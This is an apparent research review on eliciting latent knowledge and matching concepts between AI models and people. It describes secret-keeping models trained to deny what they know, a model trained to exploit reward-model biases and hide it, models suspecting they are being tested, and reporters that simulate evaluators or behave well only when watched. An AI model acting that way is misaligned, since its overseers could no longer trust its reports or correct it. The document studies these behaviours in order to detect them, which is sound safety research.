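The blog row can separate a translator from a simulator, because the bloggers had reported their own gender and five annotators got only about 60% of the pairs right. A perfect imitation of those annotators would have scored 20 points below ICM. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels also did worse than ICM. The chatbot row can't separate the two, because its "correct" answers are majority votes among four people.

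This is good evidence that a model's answers can surpass those of the available human labelers. But the model could still be simulating someone better informed, such as a linguist who has studied thousands of blogs, whose opinions would also be coherent. In another test, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Coherence can bring out a concept already prominent in the model, but it can't identify which concept a particular person has in mind.

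### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks make such methods look too good. They tested CCS, related probes and a relative of ICM that uses less compute on Llama 3.1 models. They also tested *easy-to-hard* probes, which learn from labelled easy statements, here about which of two numbers is larger. ARC's obvious training strategy takes the same approach, using labels for the vault scenarios that people can follow.

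For each maths problem, the models judged one correct and one incorrect solution, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of the two at random. The character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. On public statements about politics, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. Only a combination of many probes avoided this. These cases are informative by the standard above because what a character or a party would say differs from the truth, and the researchers can tell the two apart.

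A vault's training data would also be lopsided, since on most days nobody steals the diamond. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether they ranked malicious commands below safe ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random safe example scores above a random malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from the lopsided data exceeded 0.75. Although the easy-to-hard probe was trained on comparisons of numbers, it reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

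Wentworth wanted a method of matching concepts that could return an error when there is no match. Canavan and colleagues tested something similar by mixing maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Every method was about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. They tried two remedies, combining many probes and mixing labelled easy data with unlabelled hard data, but these helped only in some cases. Anyone using these methods where nobody can check the answers might not notice a failure.

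Research on where networks represent truth helps explain these results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes can generalize reasonably well from limited supervision. But how well they generalize depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with a "not" added. Between layers 4 and 10, probes that were nearly perfect on the original statements had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, meaning they ranked true statements below false ones almost every time. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

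*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested something nearer to human simulation. Its probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well between five kinds of truth, but they failed to detect *sycophantic* lies, which tell people what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind of statement together did detect them, so the network contains a direction that separates truth from all these falsehoods, but finding it required labelled examples of the lies. In the vault example, those would be labels for robberies that fooled everyone. Sycophantic lies were also harder to detect in chat models than in the same models before chat training, which suggests that training a model to please people can move its representation of these lies away from that of other lies.

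### Models with something to hide

Researchers can also know the truth by training it into the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family gives hints about a secret word without ever using it, another follows coded instructions without revealing them, and the third answers as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret, with or without various tools.

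The most successful method was to write the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which requires no access to the network's internals. This method and a similar one, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded over 90% of the time for coded instructions and gender, but rarely for the secret word. Methods that read activations also helped, but less. In an earlier draft, they had looked much better on the secret word, before the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. The original, narrower training had biased the activations toward the secret, which made it unrealistically easy to read.

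*Activation oracles* come closer to ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024). They fine-tuned a copy of a language model to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. The training set had about a million examples of three types: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activations. Every answer came from text the researchers already had.

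An oracle could therefore learn the shortcut of reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text would. This would be human simulation with a document in place of the video. The secret-keeping models test for this because their secrets can't be read off the prompt. The oracles, which weren't trained on activations from any secret-keeping model, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read internals. On the coded instructions, they scored 59%, compared with 52%.

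Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracles activations from prompts that contained only a name. For the open-weight models, accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. When asked directly, the models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly, so the oracles recovered some information that was not in the prompt but missed most of it.

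The oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines particular concepts that oracles fail to report even when the activations contain them. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

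Even a perfect score in these games wouldn't show that a method solves ontology identification, because the games test whether it can uncover what a model conceals, not whether it can translate a concept that people lack. Experimenters wrote each secret in ordinary language before training it into the model, and the model could usually state it in ordinary language under the right prompt.

### Explanations that must rebuild the activation

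ARC's contest included proposals to reward a reporter when a second AI could work out the predictor's internal state from its answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built something very similar at Anthropic. One network, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation, and training reduces the error

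$$\lVert h-\text{reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2$$

This needs no labels for what the activation means, although both networks first train on summaries written by another model. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

ARC had worried that the two networks would develop a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers expect that much more training might eventually produce a code.

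A more immediate problem is that explanations contain many false claims about the text the model has just read, and training barely changes the rate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) stresses that the training objective does not require each claim to be faithful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the reconstructor's error to score accounts of activations. The true account of an activation scored better than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Although low reconstruction error is good evidence that an explanation belongs to a particular activation, it is poor evidence that any given sentence in the explanation is true.

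In the vault example, the sentence that matters in an otherwise accurate paragraph about a room might be "the camera is showing a stored picture." *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective so that an explanation has to fit the whole range of activations it could describe, not just their average. This curbs the growth of false claims during training.

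Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an audit that meets the standard for a telling experiment. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained on invented research about 52 biases in the models that score chatbots. It then learned to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. An AI investigator with the verbalizer's explanations could find this motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The verbalizer's training text didn't mention the invented research, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so some of this knowledge may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

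Their results on whether a model suspects that it is being tested are harder to judge, because the model's beliefs can't be observed directly. On 10 of 16 evaluations, explanations indicated such a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed it. The researchers could only show that the measure changed in the expected direction when they made a test more realistic or altered the relevant activations. This is reasonable evidence that the measure is connected to the model's suspicion, but it doesn't show that the measure is accurate in any one case.

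In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essayist's native language. They chose questions with answers on record and removed any text that stated or implied the answer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered better from explanations of its own activations than from the text. The activations thus contained information that Qwen couldn't report when asked. This information was latent only for Qwen, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing didn't measure how well people do, so the experiment shows a gap between what a model represents and what it reports, but not a gap between the model and people.

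Explanations became less useful for dating books after the first 100 training steps, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details an auditor wants may contribute little to reconstruction and get crowded out. One of their side experiments suggests that text copied from the input might replace them. A reconstructor given only the last 12 words or word fragments of the original text, with no explanation, recovered 64% of the variance. A verbalizer that read 12 positions at once reached about 80%, and often quoted long stretches of the text. A system can therefore get much of the score by merely repeating its input.

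### Do networks arrive at the same concepts?

If capable models all came to represent the world in much the same way, and people represent it that way too, a translation should be fairly simple. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. To test this, they gave matched inputs, such as photographs and their captions, to two networks and compared which inputs each network places close together. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in networks $A$ and $B$, the agreement over $n$ inputs is

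$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Agreement between vision and language models rose with their ability, but only to about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by scrambling the pairing of inputs and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared. Networks still converged on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns from this result that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation.

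That correction may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the way the method handles the best match over many layers can make the overall convergence vanish, so the question is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the rival measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. For now, the safest finding is that models agree about which items are neighbours.

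Networks may also converge simply because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. In that case, the networks would be converging on a human view of the world rather than on the world's own structure. This would still help with translating "diamond" or "chair", but it would be less reassuring for a predictor trained on data that people don't understand. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence remains largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, as the vault's predictor does.

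Two networks can also agree about almost all neighbours but differ on the one variable that matters. Suppose both process 1,000 videos, ten of which show a faked picture. One network groups the fakes together, and the other places them among the ordinary videos they resemble. If the networks share every neighbour for the 990 ordinary videos and none for the fakes, their agreement is 0.99, but only the first distinguishes a stolen diamond from a safe one.

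For everyday objects, then, the gap between a network's ontology and ours is probably smaller than ARC's example of a room described by physical fields suggests. But nearly all the experiments above use language models, which are the most favourable case because they learn from human descriptions. The experiments also provide much less evidence about unfamiliar causes, such as a new way of corrupting a camera's memory. The networks that predicted planetary orbits without representing Newton's law show that a gap can remain even when the predictions are excellent.

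### Questions that nobody can answer yet

In all these experiments, people understand the question. They know what a secret word is, what it means for a man to have written a blog post, and what would make a solution to a maths problem wrong. The experimenters also know the answers, because they planted them, found them on record or could work them out. In ARC's hard case, such as the attack through an unknown property of transistors, the predictor has a better model of what is being asked than any person does, so nobody could supply the correct answers.

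Researchers could imitate this by having people who know nothing about a certain kind of attack label the training data, while others carry out such attacks and keep the true answers for the test. But as with ARC's human operator, a reporter that simulates the better-informed group would still pass the test.

Later events could supply some of the missing answers. Researchers could record a reporter's answer about a sealed vault, a patient's tumour or the structure of a new material before anyone can check it, then compare it with the result of a later inspection. This would test the reporter on questions people can't answer today, as long as the inspection can be trusted. In the worst case, where a plan would also falsify the results of every later inspection, no experiment can score the reporter's answer, and confidence in it would have to come from understanding how the reporter works.

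## What progress on one problem would give the other

If researchers understood a reporter well enough to trust its answers, even about a sealed vault, the owner could reject every plan that loses the diamond. But the owner would also want to know which of the remaining plans has the best consequences. That depends on what the owner values, and perhaps on events that nobody yet has the concepts to describe.

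ARC's short answer, in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, is to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If people knew everything the AI knew, this would be ordinary training from human feedback. When people lack some of those facts, ELK supplies them and people judge the actions, so the reporter never has to report anyone's values. This covers consequences that people can understand once they have the facts. For consequences they still can't understand, Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure based on delegation.

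### Delegating to a later self

A person starts by judging only what might happen to them over the next day. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock the front door tonight. One predicted future contains a version of the person who has eaten and slept well, and another contains a version who has missed a meal. The person asks the reporter what happened to each and picks the one they would rather trust with further decisions. The AI then predicts which delegate that version would pick from the same range of possible futures, and so on. If $H_n$ is the last delegate in this chain, the AI takes the action

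$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,U_{H_n}(a)$$

where $U_{H_n}(a)$ is its prediction of how much $H_n$ would like action $a$.

The person today never has to evaluate the distant future. Each judgement covers a short step, and later delegates have had more time to learn. Anyone in the chain can choose somebody else as their delegate, for example if they are about to die or know someone wiser. Because the real world is uncertain, the full version would use probability distributions over delegates. Christiano and colleagues leave open how to combine the judgements of delegates who disagree.

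The procedure would give the pointers problem a utility function that nobody has to write down or infer from behaviour. A translation alone does not provide one, since De Blanc's $U\circ\phi$ and Wentworth's $u(g(Y))$ both need a utility function at the start.

Besides honest answers to narrow questions, the procedure relies on several assumptions:

- The AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources and keeps their options open.
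- People accept a future in which AI systems look after the basics and otherwise wait for people to work out what they want.
- The AI can reason competently about what people want, and people can reason competently about their own situation.
- The AI can answer conditional questions, such as what the person would choose next week if it locked the door tonight.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict in detail what somebody at the end of a long chain would think. The AI mainly has to recognize that later people will be unhappy if they have lost their safety or their influence over events. They also argue that an AI seeking power for itself would have to plan in a similar way for its own later copies, so an AI that helps people would have little extra work.

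### How the chain could break

Small errors could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each daily choice of delegate has a 99.9% chance of being sound and that nobody can undo a bad one. The chain then has a 69% chance of staying sound for a year, but only about a 3% chance over ten years. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already entrust their lives to their future selves every day. In ordinary life, however, nothing searches millions of possible future selves for the one that looks most trustworthy. Such a search may select a person whose faults are unusually hard to see, which is one reason to delegate to a distribution of people rather than to the one who looks best.

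The procedure also has people judge predicted futures in advance, so that nobody rates the world they live in. If people rated an action after living through its results, an AI could score well by turning them into people who are easy to please. Judging in advance protects less well if the predicted world is too strange to understand, because the judges may then go by how happy its inhabitants look, and manipulated inhabitants will look happy. Short steps are meant to prevent this. A person in 2028 judges whether 2029 looks good before a person in 2029 judges 2030.

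Some manipulation would still look like ordinary life, as with the paperclip advertisement. ARC hoped to handle it by discounting any future self whose wishes differ from those of most of the others. But suppose people could breathe a hundred different mixtures of gases, and all but ordinary air slowly made them irrational. The rule would then discount the only future self who stayed rational. Christiano and colleagues would make an exception for conditions that people are adapted to, which requires the AI to recognize those conditions.

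The rule also treats a friend's good argument like the advertisement if the argument changes what someone wants. When a commenter pointed this out, Christiano agreed that the method would filter out any strong influence on people's values that they hadn't specifically asked for. People would still have to decide for themselves which influences to welcome.

Christiano has no clear answer to another difficulty. A late delegate may realize that the AI made a mistake years earlier. The AI today could still avoid that mistake, but then the delegate would never exist, so the delegate may prefer not to report it.

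### Does optimism about ELK extend to outer alignment?

Anyone optimistic about ELK should arguably also be optimistic about outer alignment, the choice of training objective, which Wentworth considers mostly a pointers problem. The older approach, value learning, trains a system to represent human values and then uses that representation as an agent's utility function. A capable agent also needs to predict people, so it ends up with a second representation of those values in its world model. The second should be easier to get, because designers can measure prediction errors directly. They could therefore train a good predictor first, elicit its knowledge of what people want, and turn this into a utility function.

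Using ELK to elicit "what people want" directly is very ambitious, since that is far from a narrow question. A more modest version elicits only narrow answers, then uses something like the delegation procedure to build a utility function from them. Someone who gives ELK a 50% chance of success, and this second step a 20% chance if ELK succeeds, should give the whole route a 10% chance. Optimism about ELK therefore raises the odds for outer alignment, by an amount that depends on how likely the second step is to succeed.

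The ambitious version also assumes that a good predictor of people must contain their values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to doubt this, because a network that predicts behaviour needs only the policy $\pi$, which it can have without separating what people want from how they fall short of it. The delegation procedure avoids most of this problem by relying on what people would choose once they know the facts, but any mistakes they make in choosing carry over into its results.

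A commenter objected that giving an agent the right utility function doesn't make the agent pursue it. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. The argument's proponent accepted the point and limited the claim to outer alignment.

### Where would the knowledge of values come from?

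Researchers who answered ARC's request for feedback on ontology identification suspected that a fully automatic solution would deliver too much. Their argument concerns a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled easy cases, and returns a reporter for one yes-or-no question. They require two things of the reporter:

- It is *conservative*, meaning that it never answers yes when the true answer is no.
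- It is *helpful*, meaning that it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Because its yes answers are always right, they can serve as new labels. If $E_t$ is the current easy set and $r_t$ the reporter trained on it, the next easy set is

$$E_{t+1}=E_t\cup\{c: r_t(c)=\text{yes}\}$$

The designers then train a new predictor and reporter, which must go beyond $E_{t+1}$. As long as the designers keep finding suitable predictors, the process can stop only when it has found every case whose true answer is yes.

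Some of those cases will require people to extend their concepts, and how they do so depends on their goals. Suppose the organizers of a paragliding event divide pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and an experienced foreign pilot arrives without a local licence. Which group this pilot belongs in depends on why the organizers made the distinction. Or suppose a plan turns an object into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. A diamond would be unharmed, but a dog would seem healthy and then starve, because its body could no longer use the food available on Earth. To extend "safe" correctly to both, a reporter would need information about what people want from diamonds and from dogs. It would need the same information to detect that it should stop before such cases.

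The labels, however, were plain factual answers about easy cases. The researchers concluded that a method with both guarantees probably can't exist, though they looked for a formal proof and found none. They did not object to people studying a network piece by piece and working out the correspondence themselves.

One reply shows that "helpful" is too weak for the argument to work. A reporter might be able to tell whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology as long as the essay has fewer than 100,000 characters. An improved version first deletes one space from the end of the essay. Repeating this gives an endless series of better reporters, each able to handle one more trailing space, but none of them understands astrology any better. A stronger guarantee would fix this. For example, if each round settled 10% of the remaining cases, 44 rounds would settle over 99% of the original cases. But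 a method could be useful for ELK without meeting that standard.

Other commenters objected that repetition can't create information. Two possible worlds may match on every label but differ on a new case, and a safe reporter then has to decline to answer. The researchers agreed, but replied that repetition might be a slow way of working out what the labels already imply. Some information also comes from the designers. A learning method needs some preference among generalizations even to guess that "unlicensed" matters and that the pilots' first names don't, and designers can supply such preferences through a regularizer.

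Perfect conservativeness is also unrealistic, and small error rates compound. If each new label independently has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, the chance of adding half a million labels without an error is less than 1 in $10^{200}$.

The most important reply is that the argument starts with only cases that have a clear answer, but its conclusion depends on cases where the concept itself is in doubt. A reporter for narrow questions can answer "ambiguous" in those cases, and a planner can choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. ELK is mainly about the many other cases that have a clear answer nobody can check, such as a theft that exploits an unknown property of transistors.

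The dog example remains a problem, because an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would think the question "Is the dog healthy?" was clear. A narrow question such as "Will the dog be able to live on its usual food?" would reveal the danger, but only if the owner thought to ask it. The delegation procedure answers the researchers' puzzle by getting its information about values from people's judgements at every step, but it has the same weakness, because those judgements are limited by the questions people ask.

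### From a theory of pointers to a reporter

In the other direction, suppose someone solved the pointers problem with a general account of when a variable in one model corresponds to a variable in another. That account would specify the translation $\tau$, and therefore the direct translator. How much work remained would depend on the form of the account.

If a solution to the pointers problem came with an efficient algorithm that computes $\tau$ for any predictor, designers could run the algorithm instead of training a reporter. If it provided only a test for whether a proposed translation is correct, they would still have to find a translation that passes. A translation with only 60 independent yes-or-no choices has $2^{60}$ versions, and testing one per second would take about 37 billion years. A test that also measured how close a translation is to correct would be far more useful, because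 designers could use that measure as the penalty $R$ that ARC was looking for and train with gradient descent. The training would still have to stay within ARC's limit on computation.

Training would also have to apply the account to the network's internals, because Friedl and colleagues showed that rewarding good answers can produce a simulator even when no translation is needed.

One researcher had hoped that very good models of human irrationality might solve outer alignment. This approach requires a translation, and the researcher later concluded that anyone who had it should probably use it for ELK directly. There would still be some need for a theory of irrationality, because people who knew the facts might still choose badly for other reasons.

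The same researcher pointed out that many other plans depend on a translation. Some people want to find an AI's own concept of human values and direct its planning toward it. Others want to check whether an AI is thinking about seizing power, or whether they have interpreted a neuron correctly. Each plan needs a way to tell whether a human concept and something inside a network are the same.

### Which partial results carry over

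Complete solutions may be a long way off, so it matters more in practice whether partial results on one problem help with the other.

| Partial result | What it gives ELK | What it gives the pointers problem |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem that a translation exists | Assurance that some questions have something to translate | Assurance that some of the things people value have a counterpart |
| A regularizer that selects the direct translator | Honest answers to clear questions | The inputs to a utility function, but not the function |
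| A counterexample to a rule for matching models | A reason not to train with the rule | A reason not to define correspondence by it |
| A probe that works on a current model | Answers to one kind of question in one network | Very little, because a planner would exploit its errors |

Existence theorems, such as those about natural latents, apply to both problems almost unchanged because they are about pairs of models and involve neither reporters nor values.

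A regularizer could work without anyone knowing what correspondence is. For example, a penalty on computation time might happen to favour translation in one type of network. Designers would then have $\tau$ for that network, and could use it in an AI's objective wherever people can state what they want in terms of clear facts. The penalty would not help them choose between Armstrong and Mindermann's rival explanations of a person's behaviour, because it only compares ways of reading a network.

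Some counterexamples apply to both problems, depending on what they refute. De Blanc's matching rule translates a perfect fake as a safe diamond, so it fails both for a reporter and for an AI that acts on the translation. A reporter that hides a code in its choice of words is a problem only for ELK, while ghosts are mainly a problem for pointers. Friedl and colleagues derive their theorem about ELK from a broader result that applies to both problems. If two goals recommend the same behaviour throughout training but differ elsewhere, a training method that accepts any agent that does well in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. That wrong goal could be to answer as the evaluator would, or to make the world look good to the people watching.

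Of the progress on ELK, probes carry over least to the pointers problem. A probe that misses some of a language model's lies may still be useful to the people who run the model, but a planner that maximizes the probe's output will seek out the cases the probe gets wrong. A planner guided by a reporter's answers will likewise seek out the reporter's errors.

### What neither solution supplies

A network can contain a perfect translation and have no incentive to use it. Friedl and colleagues compare ELK with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, so the auctioneer learns valuations they could have kept private. But this incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object each time, whereas a reporter must keep answering honestly after training, when no reward depends on its answers.

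In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains why more training may not provide this motivation. Penalties for bad behaviour can produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid being caught. A model whose main goal was to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Christiano puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods fail before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. An explanation of why a network answers correctly in training might show that it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained, which neither a translation nor a utility function would show.

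Research on ELK might still help here. In ELK, training has to favour an honest reporter over a human simulator with the same loss. Similarly, it has to favour an agent with good goals over one that behaves well only while people are testing it. Christiano and colleagues expected that the same techniques would probably apply to both, but nobody has yet found one that works for ELK in the worst case.

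Solving either problem would not necessarily protect people against manipulation. A reporter can truthfully predict that a person will be content next year, and an AI can correctly identify the contentment it is supposed to bring about, but the person might still not have approved of how they came to be content. A solution to the pointers problem could cover this only if it also identified what "what I would want without undue influence" refers to, and that is among the least clear concepts people have.

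A predictor may build new learning systems as part of its work, and a translation of the predictor's variables would not cover the variables in those systems. In the extreme case, such a system could be an AI quite unlike today's neural networks, with its own alignment problem. Christiano and colleagues leave that problem to future people and their AI systems, and aim only to ensure that those AI systems are motivated to solve it.
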